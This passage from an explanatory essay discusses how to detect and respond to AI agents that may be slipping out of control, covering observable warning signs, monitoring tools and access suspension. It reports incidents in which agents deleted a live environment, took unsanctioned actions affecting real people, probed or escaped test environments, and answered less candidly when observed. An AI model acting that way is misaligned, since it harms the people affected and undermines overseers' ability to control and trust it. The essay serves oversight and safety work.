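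*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 practitioners from fields such as cybersecurity, human rights investigation and AI safety. Several doubted that an observer could detect an AI system's intent, or that methods designed for human adversaries would transfer directly. The paper lists 12 observable traces and rates how feasible and how informative each is. It gives round-the-clock activity at machine speed a low rating because such activity is easy to mimic.

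The interviewees preferred signs that don't require a guess about motive. One is over-thoroughness, or doing far more than a task needs. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud computing business that was assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The incident seems to fit, although Bollinger and colleagues cite it to show that tests before release can miss problems that start in real use. Another sign is a mismatch between means and ends, where a system uses very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal, such as breaking into a university's server to finish an analysis.

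Over-thoroughness is similar to the American standard for suspicious questions, which is whether someone asks for more detail than their role requires. It probably has the same weakness of producing false alarms. Users often like an agent to do a bit more than they asked, so a monitor that flagged every answer that did so would flag many harmless ones.

Nobody has validated either list. Bollinger and colleagues say that their frameworks are exploratory and that they had no confirmed case of lost control to test them on. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology's web summary of the February framework, says there was not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control. The break-ins have since provided some real incidents, but a proper test would also need harmless sessions for comparison. Researchers have at least tested the TRAP-18, despite its faults,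 in several comparisons with people who never attacked.

### Responding to a suspicious query

When the backup agent asks who gets an alert if logging fails, its supervisor can answer and ask the reason for the question. This takes almost no effort and may clear up a misunderstanding, but the agent's reply may not be candid. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when answering follow-up questions if it was told that no outside observer would see its answers.

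A supervisor can also say clearly what is off limits. When Anthropic added clues to Opus 4.7's session that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Mythos 5 was much harder to deter. A clear limit still makes later behaviour easier to interpret, because an agent that crosses it is less likely to be confused. The agent should also have a way to abandon the job and report that it can't be done, which the early version of Opus 4.6 apparently lacked.

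If the agent looks for a way around a refusal, or turns to systems unrelated to backups, the company has grounds to remove permissions the repair doesn't require and to hold risky actions until a person approves them. The reviewer should see the task and the agent's actions as well as its reasoning, since the reasoning alone can mislead. Saving the session would let investigators rerun it later.

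Some steps have to be automatic because an agent can act before anyone reads the alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a program that looks for models aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape it, or unexpectedly getting online. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so nobody has to determine the model's motive first. Bot Mutiny reports that after the October cases, Anthropic built tools that blocked all of them in testing. That is to be expected of tools built with those cases in mind. Data on how the tools handle unfamiliar cases and how many harmless tasks they interrupt would be more informative.

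The strongest response is to suspend access, for one agent or all of them. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. The UK's AI Security Institute no longer allows such access by default in its security tests either. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off, had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs at the institute.

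Cutting off every agent is easy to justify when one run in five is harmful. But harmful sessions are probably far rarer in ordinary office work, so a company that suspended every agent for asking about logs would mostly be stopping useful work.

Developers should also avoid training agents to stop asking questions. Like penalizing written reasoning, this might remove the warning sign without stopping the tampering. Careful agents would also stop asking, even when they needed to know whether they were allowed to continue.
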